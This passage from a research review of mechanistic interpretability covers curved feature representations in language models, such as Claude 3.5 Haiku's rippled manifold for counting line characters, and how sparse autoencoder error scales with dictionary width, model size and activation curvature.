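The reply is convincing, but it shows only that circles are compatible with additivity. Engels and colleagues replaced everything outside the circle with an average, so their edits could not show whether the circle adds cleanly to the rest of the activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark came closer to testing this. They modelled the activation at the last token of a sum as the helix for a plus the helix for b plus the helix for a + b, and this approximation preserved much of the activation's effect on the answer. The trigonometric identity they suspect the model uses involves multiplication, but that would not count against additivity, because it concerns how the model computes a new feature, not how it stores one.

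| Finding | One direction per feature | Composition as addition | Intensity as scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for days and months | Contradicted | Compatible, not tested | Supported: the angle determines the day |
| Helix for numbers | Contradicted | Supported at the last token | Not tested |
| Spiral for elements | Contradicted, on weaker evidence | Not tested | Not tested |
| Onion code in small GRUs | Contradicted | Satisfied | Contradicted |

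The circles also support intensity as scaling. In GPT-2, the first principal component of each group of latents mostly reflected how strongly the feature was active, and this strength set the circle's radius. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone, as Olah's second property requires.

Olah also considered a third property, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but he was not sure it belonged in the definition. The onion code would also lack this property. Of these findings, only the onion code would force interpretability researchers to rethink their basic approach if it turned out to be common in language models.

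### What the examples reveal about size

Lee and colleagues list six papers as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. The language models they list for these papers have at most 8 billion parameters, except for Lei and Cooper's 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers also studied days, months, numbers and chemical elements, for which the shape to expect was obvious. The list therefore reflects which models and concepts researchers chose, and it can't show whether curved features become more common as models grow.

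Curved features do not seem to require a large model. GPT-2 small has circles for days and months but cannot do arithmetic with them, while models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have similar circles and use them for this arithmetic. Lei and Cooper found their spiral in a large model, but they did not repeat the edits on smaller ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of other sizes may learn different algorithms for addition.

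Only Csordás and colleagues varied network size systematically while keeping the task fixed, and their larger networks came closer to using separate linear subspaces. The networks had to distinguish nearly 300 combinations of token and position, which is more than the 64 dimensions of one network but far fewer than the 1,024 of another. A frontier model has far more dimensions than either but must also represent far more features, so the result would apply to frontier models only if width grows quickly enough relative to the number of features.

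## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters along a curve

Most of the curved features that researchers have tested by editing activations come from open models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found several in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose internals they could access because they work at Anthropic. The model's size is unpublished, but it belongs to the company's smaller and cheaper line. They traced the computation that determines where the model ends a line of text, from the first layers to the output.

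### Fitting words into a line

Source code, emails and court rulings often have a maximum line length. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline (the character that ends a line) when the next word will not fit. The model can't see how full the line is, as a person can, because it receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token contains.

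In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the current line ends with "also called", at 42 characters. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" needs ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. To do this, it must count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written.

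Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. To find the features involved, the researchers used a crosscoder with 10 million latents, a relative of the SAE that shares one dictionary across several layers.

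The researchers had first tried using only probes and edits, and made little progress. Some of their probes targeted a mixture of the current count and the line width, which the model represents separately. They also hadn't expected the line width to appear only on newline tokens. They learned from the latents which quantities to look for.

### A nearly perfect linear fit to a curve

A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but this result alone is not enough to conclude that Haiku has a single direction for the count.

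Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. They needed six principal components to capture 95% of the variance in these averages. If the count had a single direction, the averages would lie along a line, and one component would capture nearly all the variance. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three they form a more complicated twist.

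A half circle shows how both results can be true. If the counts are evenly spaced along it, the best linear readout of their order has an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986, almost the same as the probe's score on Haiku. Haiku's curve is not a half circle, but the same reasoning applies. A linear regression fits well if the curve advances fairly steadily in some direction, even if it bends in other dimensions.

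The size of the errors would not have revealed the curve either. A classifier with a separate linear probe for each of the 150 counts had a typical error of 5 characters. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would correspond to a typical error of just over 5.

Ten latents cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. For most counts, about two latents are active. Gurnee and colleagues compare the latents to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. When they rebuilt the activations from these ten latents alone, the averages stayed close to the original curve, with slight kinks near each latent's vector.

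Other researchers have found that linear readouts can work locally on a curve, with different directions for different parts of it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) trained separate linear probes on a model's activations to recognise normal-distribution means between 300 and 700. Together the probes described the curved representation well, but because of the curvature, each direction was valid only over a limited range. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, steering along the curve for release dates changed a model's answers about when songs, films and books came out, so that curve affects behaviour too.

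### Why six dimensions instead of one or 150

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts distinct. If the counts lay along a single dimension, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to stay distinguishable despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale activations before most computations, which would push the larger counts on that line closer together.

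Giving each of 150 character counts its own orthogonal direction would keep the counts distinct, but it would take up 150 dimensions. It would also tolerate errors poorly, because the vector for 41 would be no more similar to the vector for 42 than to the vector for 140.

Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. That is easy in 150 dimensions, so the researchers calculated what happens when we compress the arrangement into fewer. They put the counts on a circle to avoid treating the two ends separately. If only very close neighbours should be similar, the best five-dimensional version gives two counts separated by an angle Δ a cosine similarity of

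(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

The cosine similarity between the vectors for two character counts is 1 when the counts are the same. It falls to −0.25 when they are about 104° apart on the circle, then rises to 0.2 when they are on opposite sides. This rebound, called ringing, corresponds to ripples in the curve. Haiku's average activations, its probes and the vectors of its latents all show this pattern.

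The sines and cosines in this formula are the ones Karkada and colleagues derived from word statistics. They fit Haiku's curve well, explaining at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number of directions. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a similar rippled curve.

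Gurnee and colleagues call rippled curves optimal, but they showed this only for simplified models. Those models use a closed circle, although a line of text has a beginning and an end. The researchers also chose the number of dimensions themselves. Their calculations explain why a compressed code should ripple, but not why Haiku uses about six dimensions or why its latents cover wider ranges at higher counts.

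### From the count to the line break

Haiku builds the curve mainly with attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that these heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLP layers do. In the first layer, each important head attends to the last newline until the line is a few tokens long, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough count of the tokens in the line. The head converts that count to characters using an average of about four characters per token, and adjusts the result if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short.

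While one of these heads attends to the newline, for about four tokens, its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops, its output indicates about 40. Each first-layer head writes almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

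Next, the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at the newline tokens. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another. It attends most to the earlier tokens whose results have the largest inner product with the current token's result. Suppose the count i and the width w were each stored along a single direction. Their inner product would be proportional to

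i × w

which grows steadily as the line fills, without any special value near the limit. If the two quantities lie on circles at angles θ(i) and θ(w), a head can rotate one circle by a fixed angle φ, and the inner product becomes proportional to

cos(θ(w) − θ(i) − φ)

This is largest when the count is a fixed distance below the width, whatever the width is. Haiku's curves are more complicated than circles, but some of its heads do something similar. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and it is highest when the two numbers are equal. After the matrix of one of these heads transforms the vectors, their similarity reaches nearly 1 and is highest when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full.

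A single attention head can't distinguish all the relevant numbers of remaining characters. One head, for example, gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. Haiku adds the outputs of about three heads with different offsets, and the sum traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the relevant values.

The final step, near the end of the network, is close to linear. Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in orthogonal subspaces, each with only moderate curvature. When Gurnee and colleagues added the average vectors for each pair of values, a flat boundary separated the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, the same boundary predicted newlines with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors come from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

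### Deleting, replacing and disrupting the count

To check that Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace containing it from one early layer. They compared this with deleting a random subspace of the same size. Deleting the curve's subspace made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and changed them little elsewhere. This kind of test can damage unrelated features that share the subspace, but they thought this was less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token.

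They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example. If a is the original activation, μ₄₂ is the average activation at 42 characters and μ_c is the average at some other count c, the edited activation is

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, and only within the six-dimensional subspace. This was enough to change whether Haiku started a new line.

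This is better evidence of additivity than Engels and colleagues' edits to the weekday circle, which replaced everything outside the circle with an average. This edit left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model still responded to the new count as if it were one term in a sum. But the published edit uses a single sentence and measures only newline prediction, so it does not show that the count adds cleanly to every other feature. It also doesn't test whether scaling represents intensity. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of the activation's projection onto the subspace as the model's confidence in its count, but their edit moves the activation along the curve without varying that length separately.

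The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to predict a mistake. In listings of changes to source code, the count may need to start from the characters "@@", and some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline attend to "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the same heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the newline properly.

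They then inserted 180 different two-character sequences. Haiku originally gave the newline a probability of 0.79, and the newline remained its most likely prediction after most insertions. The few sequences that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly other code symbols, such as ">>" and "||". Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more, which supports the proposed mechanism better than the "@@" result alone.

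### Ten latents or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. We can describe a count by listing which latents are active and how strongly, or by giving a position on the curve. Similarly, we can describe the computation in a head that compares count with width as a table of interactions between latents, or as one curve rotating against another.

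Apart from reconstruction error, the description in terms of latents is accurate but needlessly complicated. If ten latents cover the range of counts and another ten cover the range of widths, the table of their pairs has 100 entries, while the geometric description needs one rotation. The researchers call the extra effort of working with separate latents a "complexity tax".

Avoiding that problem requires knowing which quantity the curve represents. Characters are easy to count, so the researchers could label every token and compute the averages. They had no such labels for the features that choose the next word, so they relied on latents alone there. They describe their success as proof that such a simplification can exist, not as a general method for finding one. They probably would not have found the curve without the latents, but dozens of these at first seemed only vaguely related to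 newlines, and their roles became clear only on the synthetic text.

Dictionaries do not always divide a curve this neatly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs often represent a curve with a redundant mixture of latents, some active over short stretches and others over much of it. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that latents for the size of numbers rose and fell erratically and did not form an orderly series that would reveal the quantity. A researcher could reconstruct activations well with such a dictionary and still miss the curve.

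SAE dictionaries of three sizes contained latents with very similar ranges on Haiku's curve, including the gradual widening. The larger dictionaries did not keep adding latents to tile the curve ever more finely, which *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) suggested an SAE might do. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line, where the count is zero, determines how the latents are arranged.

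The latents did split somewhat by line width. Of three latents active at roughly 20 to 45 characters, one was active at every width, one mostly in wide text and one mostly near the end of the line. These latents combine the count with a second quantity rather than dividing the curve into shorter stretches. Three dictionaries and one curve are too little evidence to say whether other features behave the same way.

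### The same task in small models

Much smaller models also learn to break lines, so Haiku's curve is not evidence that larger models become less linear. An earlier study by Michaud and colleagues grouped the predictions of the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, by type of skill, and line breaking was among the 400 largest groups.

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve itself in open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the newlines, and fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer. The table gives their results at each model's best layer. The last column is the share of variance that three principal components hold after averaging the activations at each count:

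| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer | Linear probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, across sizes | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75%, across sizes | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
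| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |

Larger models do better within some families. Pythia improves sharply between 160 million and 410 million parameters, and Qwen3 scores 39.0% at 0.6 billion and at least 60.7% at 1.7 billion and above. But Pythia-410m predicted more than three times as many newlines correctly as GPT-2-XL, a larger model that scored 19.7%. Sinii and Balagansky think the difference has more to do with training data, and how much wrapped text it contained, than with size.

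The models with good linear fits had smooth curves, with the counts in order. In Llama and Gemma-2, SAE latents peaked at different counts across nearly the whole line and together reproduced most of the curve. Their automatic labels often left out the latents' role in counting.

The open models' curves fit mostly into three dimensions, while Haiku's averages needed six to capture 95% of the variance. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts more ripples in wider models, so the difference could be an effect of size. But the share of variance in three components does not fall steadily with size among the open models, and the two studies used different text. Sinii and Balagansky wrapped all their text at 150 characters, so the count and the number of characters remaining always added up to about 150. Their probes could not distinguish the two, which may be why the best layers came later than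 in Haiku. They also made no edits, so they did not show that the open models use the curve.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* reports similar curves for the depth of nested brackets and the column of a table in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. In the middle and late layers, a single component explained more than 90% of the variance. For half a circle, the first component explains only 84%, so these curves are much closer to straight lines than Haiku's. The bracket result is less certain because the probes had partly learned to recognise particular bracket characters and did not work reliably on new ones.

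## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained as they and their models grow

A probe or an edit tests one feature that a researcher chose in advance, while a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error covers the whole activation, including features nobody has thought to look for. If each activation is a sum of a few feature vectors, a larger dictionary should contain more of those vectors and leave less of the activation unexplained. Researchers have therefore measured how quickly the error falls as dictionaries grow, and whether it falls more slowly for larger models.

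### GPT-4 and an error that levels off

The first measurements on a frontier model were made in 2024 on GPT-4, which was then still among the most capable models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's residual stream, taken five-sixths of the way through the network. Their TopK design keeps the k most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly.

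They measured error relative to a baseline that always guesses the average activation. An error of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 is no better than the baseline. For dictionaries with n latents, k of them active, the error followed

L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term is the error that a wider dictionary can remove. A(k) sets its size, and the exponent α(k) sets how fast it shrinks. B(k) is the floor, the error that remains however wide the dictionary becomes. With the constants that Gao and colleagues fitted, α is 0.181 at k = 50. Doubling the dictionary then reduces the first term by about 12%, and halving that term takes about 46 times as many latents. At k = 50 the formula gives the following errors, where the last row extrapolates far beyond anything they trained:

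| Latents | Error that width can remove | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 16 million | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

At 16 million latents, the floor accounts for about 70% of the error. Using a hundred times more latents would lower the error on GPT-4 only from 0.27 to 0.23. Olah's San Francisco estimate implied an increase of that size for Claude. Doubling k would lower the floor by about 6%.

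Gao and colleagues were not sure there should be a floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary compresses very poorly.

The part that the autoencoder leaves unexplained affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream activations with reconstructions from their largest dictionary, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A more common score compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. On that score, the same dictionary preserved 98.2% of performance. Gao and colleagues consider this score misleading because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores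 well.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

OpenAI also had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, so Gao and colleagues could test the effect of scale directly. With k fixed at 32, they found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse, so doubling the number of latents reduced the error less in larger models. They show this result in a graph, but the text gives neither the exponents nor the number of extra latents.

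The result does not show that larger models are less linear, because a larger model may have more features active at once, and a fixed k would force the SAE to leave out a larger share of them. In the formula for GPT-4, the exponent falls from 0.16 at k = 32 to 0.13 at k = 16. If a larger model used twice as many features per token, holding k at 32 might lower its exponent similarly, even if every feature had its own direction. A fairer comparison would raise k in proportion to the number of active features, but nobody knows that number for any large model.

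Errors are also hard to compare between models. A personal research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), reports that at fixed sparsity, the share of variance that SAEs explain in middle layers can rise with model size while the reconstructions preserve the model's behaviour less well. Its author attributes this to how the variance of activations changes with scale, but says the log does not establish a scaling law. The evidence is weak, but the mechanism is plausible because a few directions with very large variance can dominate this measure whether or not the model relies on them.

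### Missing boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic published its own study of a commercial model in the same year. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of three sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens:

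| Latents | Dead | Still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents. Dead latents are a training problem and reveal little about the model. Gao and colleagues changed how training starts and added a loss term that revives dead latents, and only 7% of their 16 million latents were dead. Their dictionary had more working latents than Anthropic's, which was twice as wide.

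All three of Anthropic's dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. Some of the unexplained variance comes from concepts that the dictionaries lack. According to a summary of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To check for a concept, they gave the model text about it, generated descriptions of the five most active latents, and had a person judge whether any description matched. Concepts that were rarer in the training text were more likely to lack their own latent.

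Templeton and colleagues conclude that how often a concept occurs is systematically related to the dictionary size needed to find it. This supports the idea that activations contain a long tail of rare features. But Smith's objection still applies, because a model could name a borough without having a vector dedicated to it.

Nobody knows how long the tail is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside commentary, offers a guess of about 67 million features, of which the working latents would cover roughly a sixth. The guess assumes that Claude 3 Sonnet's activations have about 8,200 dimensions and that the number of features a model can represent is proportional to the square of that width. Anthropic has not published the model's size or anything that would confirm the rule.

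### Splitting the error in two

A missing feature leaves a recognisable kind of error. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature vectors that are nearly at right angles, and the dictionary lacks one of them. The error then contains that feature's contribution, and a linear map can recover it by projecting the activation onto the missing direction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used this idea to divide the error into two parts. For an activation x with reconstruction SAE(x), they fitted the matrix M that best predicts the error from the activation:

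x − SAE(x) = Mx + r

They call Mx the linear error and the remainder r the nonlinear error.

They applied the method to 329 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. It predicted less for wider dictionaries, as we would expect if those dictionaries contain more of the missing features. In the two middle layers they studied most closely, however, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries widened, if the number of active latents stayed the same. It shrank somewhat in four other layers, but these layers had too few SAEs for a firm conclusion.

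An SAE can produce nonlinear error even when the model's features are linear. Suppose a feature has a single direction and a strength between 0 and 1, and the SAE keeps fewer latents active by ignoring any strength below 0.3. The error then equals the full strength up to 0.3 and drops to zero above it. No linear map can reproduce that pattern, but the nonlinearity comes from the SAE's cutoff rather than from the feature.

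Engels, Smith and Tegmark explain the constant part in a similar way. In their model of the error, widening the dictionary removes only the error from features it previously lacked. Dense structure that no small set of latents can capture still contributes error, as do the SAE's mistakes on features already in its dictionary. They suspect that these mistakes make up most of the nonlinear error.

To test this account, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations, so that they knew the true features. They added noise to the SAE's output to imitate its mistakes, and this noise had a correlation of 0.90 with their estimate of the mistakes. They also added noise to its input to imitate dense structure, and this noise had a correlation of 0.98 with their estimate of dense structure. The method failed when they built the activations from random vectors instead, so it depends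 on how the feature vectors are arranged.

To improve the SAE's choice of latents, they also replaced the encoder, which computes the latents' activity, with a slower search through the same dictionary for each activation. The total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so a weak encoder explains little of the nonlinear error. The dictionary's vectors could still be wrong. The limit on active latents also matters, because the nonlinear error fell in SAEs that allowed more active latents.

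If the nonlinear error consisted of features the first SAE had missed, a second SAE should be able to find them. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error alone left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are what we would expect if the nonlinear error contained fewer missing features than the linear error, but they are small. The linear error does not consist entirely of missing features either. When the researchers extrapolated the trend in total error to very large dictionaries, some linear error remained, which they attribute to dense structure.

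### Are the errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Gurnee found that inserting SAE reconstructions into a model increased its loss several times as much as random changes of the same size did, though the amount varied between layers. He called the errors pathological because they seemed to remove exactly what the model needed. Engels, Smith and Tegmark recount how Heimersheim, first with Mendel and then with Lee, revised this conclusion by moving each activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations instead of a random direction. SAE errors did no more damage than these changes.

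The two comparisons differ because a random direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions mostly misses the directions in which activations vary, so it should have little effect on later layers. Under the revised result, SAE errors are about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size. This still suggests that the errors have structure, because if they were mostly unstructured noise, as in Gao and colleagues' extreme case, they should have behaved like the random changes.

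### Layer by layer through Gemma 2

Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to one layer of GPT-4, but SAE error varies greatly from layer to layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the shape of the activations explains this variation, using 844 SAEs from Google DeepMind's open Gemma Scope collection. The SAEs cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B.

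For each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension from nearest-neighbour distances, as Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues had done. To estimate curvature, they fitted one flat space to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then computed the share of variance that each flat space missed. The two shares are about equal on a flat surface, but on a curved one the flat space fitted to the larger neighbourhood misses more. They also measured how quickly the flat space turns between neighbouring points and how uneven the intrinsic dimension is. They measured the geometry on one set of documents and the SAE error on another.

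Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, too few to fit a floor, so Zaher and colleagues first fitted an exponent without one at every layer, with 50 latents active. The exponent was high near the input, fell in the middle layers, and peaked about five-sixths of the way through the model. The peak was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues found at the same relative depth in GPT-4, a much larger model.

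Curvature alone explained 98% of the variation in this exponent between the layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Since both curvature and the exponent change gradually with depth, this fit could be a coincidence. To check, the researchers left blocks of neighbouring layers out of the fit and predicted their exponents. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted them with an R² of 0.83 in the 2B model and 0.96 in the 9B model, better than any curve based on depth alone. A formula fitted to curvature in the 2B model also predicted the 9B model's exponents, with an R² of 0.92.

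Only three layers in each of the two models had SAEs of enough different widths to fit a floor. In both models, the floor was higher in layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension. This is suggestive at best, because three layers would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and would do so in both models one time in 36.

Those fits also change the meaning of the main result. Across the three layers of the 2B model, the exponent dropped from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose when the formula had no floor, but stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when it included one. Omitting the floor makes the removable error appear to fall more slowly than it does. Curvature therefore mainly predicted the height of the floor.

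### Curvature and dimension in 150 artificial surfaces

In Gemma's layers, curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate. Zaher and colleagues therefore built 150 artificial surfaces inside a 128-dimensional space and varied the two properties independently. The surfaces had between 4 and 16 intrinsic dimensions, and 13 of them were exactly flat. The SAEs had between 256 and 4,096 latents, with 32 active at a time. For surfaces of at least seven dimensions, the two properties explained these shares of the variation in the results:

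| Result | Intrinsic dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast error falls with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error at the largest width | 23% | 51% | 76% |

Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature was the main influence on the error that remained. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

A simple case shows why dimension affects how fast the error falls as latents are added. Suppose each latent alone has to represent the activations near it. On a circle, doubling the number of latents halves the distance to the nearest one, which cuts the squared error to about a quarter. On a 20-dimensional surface, halving that distance takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many latents.

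Curvature matters because k active latents can only span a flat piece of space with k dimensions. A surface with d dimensions can bend into as many as d(d + 1)/2 others, so following the bend may require

d + d(d + 1)/2

active latents. With six dimensions this comes to 27, which is within the 32 that the artificial SAEs could use. With seven it comes to 35, which is over the limit. The six Gemma layers with fitted floors have intrinsic dimensions of roughly 15 to 26 and would need between 135 and 377 active latents, far more than the 50 used in the analysis.

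In an appendix, Zaher and colleagues argue that this leftover would survive even in an infinitely wide dictionary. That seems too strong because, as Gao and colleagues point out, such a dictionary could have a latent for every possible direction and so reconstruct each activation with one active latent. It would explain nothing, but it shows that a fitted floor applies to the widths people can train and isn't an absolute limit. The main text of *The Geometric Wall* is more careful and claims only that added width reduces the leftover slowly over that range.

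The implications for larger models are unclear. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension stays near ten in models of up to 12 billion parameters. If that holds as models grow further, and if intrinsic dimension determines how fast error falls, error should fall about as fast in large models as in small ones. In the GPT-4 series, however, it fell more slowly in the larger models. The fixed k of 32 could explain this, as could a higher error floor in the larger models, since a floor makes the curve look flatter. No one appears to have published curvature measurements for the GPT-4 series that would help decide between these explanations.

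### Rare features, curved structure or poor training

The remaining error could come from rare features that no dictionary yet contains, from structure that a sum of a few fixed vectors approximates poorly, or from flaws in how researchers train SAEs.

If there are endlessly many features, and the frequency of the i-th most common is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), then the features missing from a dictionary of the n most common ones account for a share of all feature occurrences proportional to n^(−a). This is a power law of the same form as the first term in Gao and colleagues' formula. If rare features have their own directions, a linear map can also predict the error from leaving them out, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that a linear map predicts much of the error. Together with the missing boroughs, this makes rare features the best explanation for the part of the error that keeps shrinking,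 unless many of the added latents merely tile curves that smaller dictionaries already cover. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* raises that possibility.

Rare features don't easily explain the floor, because a power law has no floor unless the frequencies start to fall more slowly beyond the widths tested. Rare features also don't obviously explain why errors are harder to reduce in layers with more curvature. Curved structure predicts both results. It also predicts that allowing more active latents will lower the floor, as observed.

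Researchers cannot tell curved features from non-additive ones by SAE error alone, because a few fixed vectors fit the activations badly in both cases. They would have to check whether a feature's contribution stays the same when other features change, as researchers did for one sentence by editing Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count.

Training faults are easiest to recognise when a wider dictionary does worse. A wide dictionary can always reproduce a narrower one and leave its other latents unused, so the lowest achievable error can't rise with width. Yet in the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the dictionary with 128,000 latents had a higher error than the one with 16,000. The likely cause is too little training. Gemma Scope's widest SAEs were trained on 16 billion tokens, and Zaher and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 60 billion to converge, based on the trend that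 Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-4. Undertraining at the largest widths flattens the curve of error against width, which can look exactly like a floor on the error.

Insufficient training probably doesn't explain all of the remaining error. Gao and colleagues found an error floor in SAEs that they had trained until the error stopped improving. Zaher and colleagues used the same stopping rule at every width in their artificial experiment, and the remaining error still depended on curvature.

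Longer training can change which vectors an SAE's dictionary contains even when it barely changes the reconstruction error. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared SAEs trained from different random starting points. Their error levelled off early in training, when their dictionaries were no more alike than random ones. In a small network trained on modular arithmetic, the error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the dictionaries kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes. The study found the same delay in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters.

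Low reconstruction error is also weak evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs had similar reconstruction scores on the trained models and the random copies. An SAE can exploit structure that comes from the text and the architecture alone, so low error on a frontier model would not prove that the model's learned features are linear.

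Each explanation therefore probably accounts for some of the error. The evidence that rare features contribute is strongest for the linear part. It is still unknown how much of the nonlinear part comes from curvature and how much from the SAE's own mistakes, because Engels, Smith and Tegmark did not measure curvature, and Zaher and colleagues did not split the error into linear and nonlinear parts.

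### SAEs for models of up to 27 billion parameters

Separating these effects by model size would require SAEs trained the same way on several models from one family. Google DeepMind released such a set in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 at 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, a hundredfold range. The new SAEs use Matryoshka training, in which nested dictionaries of increasing size are each trained to reconstruct the activation. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* page that this method resolved flaws in earlier SAEs, so comparing the new SAEs with the older collection could also show how much of the error came from training.

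No one appears to have published SAE errors across the five model sizes or repeated Zaher and colleagues' measurements on those models. One test would be to compare layers with similar curvature and intrinsic dimension in the small and large models. Size would matter only through geometry if the error floors matched, but higher floors in the larger models would need another explanation. The team that made the SAEs may not run this test, since it wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

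## Why features split, and whether splitting is a sign of curvature

A wider dictionary explains more of an activation, but not all of its extra latents represent features that a smaller dictionary lacks. Some come from feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. Dorrell (2026) recounts one of their examples in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. A small SAE had a single latent for base64, a format that writes data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

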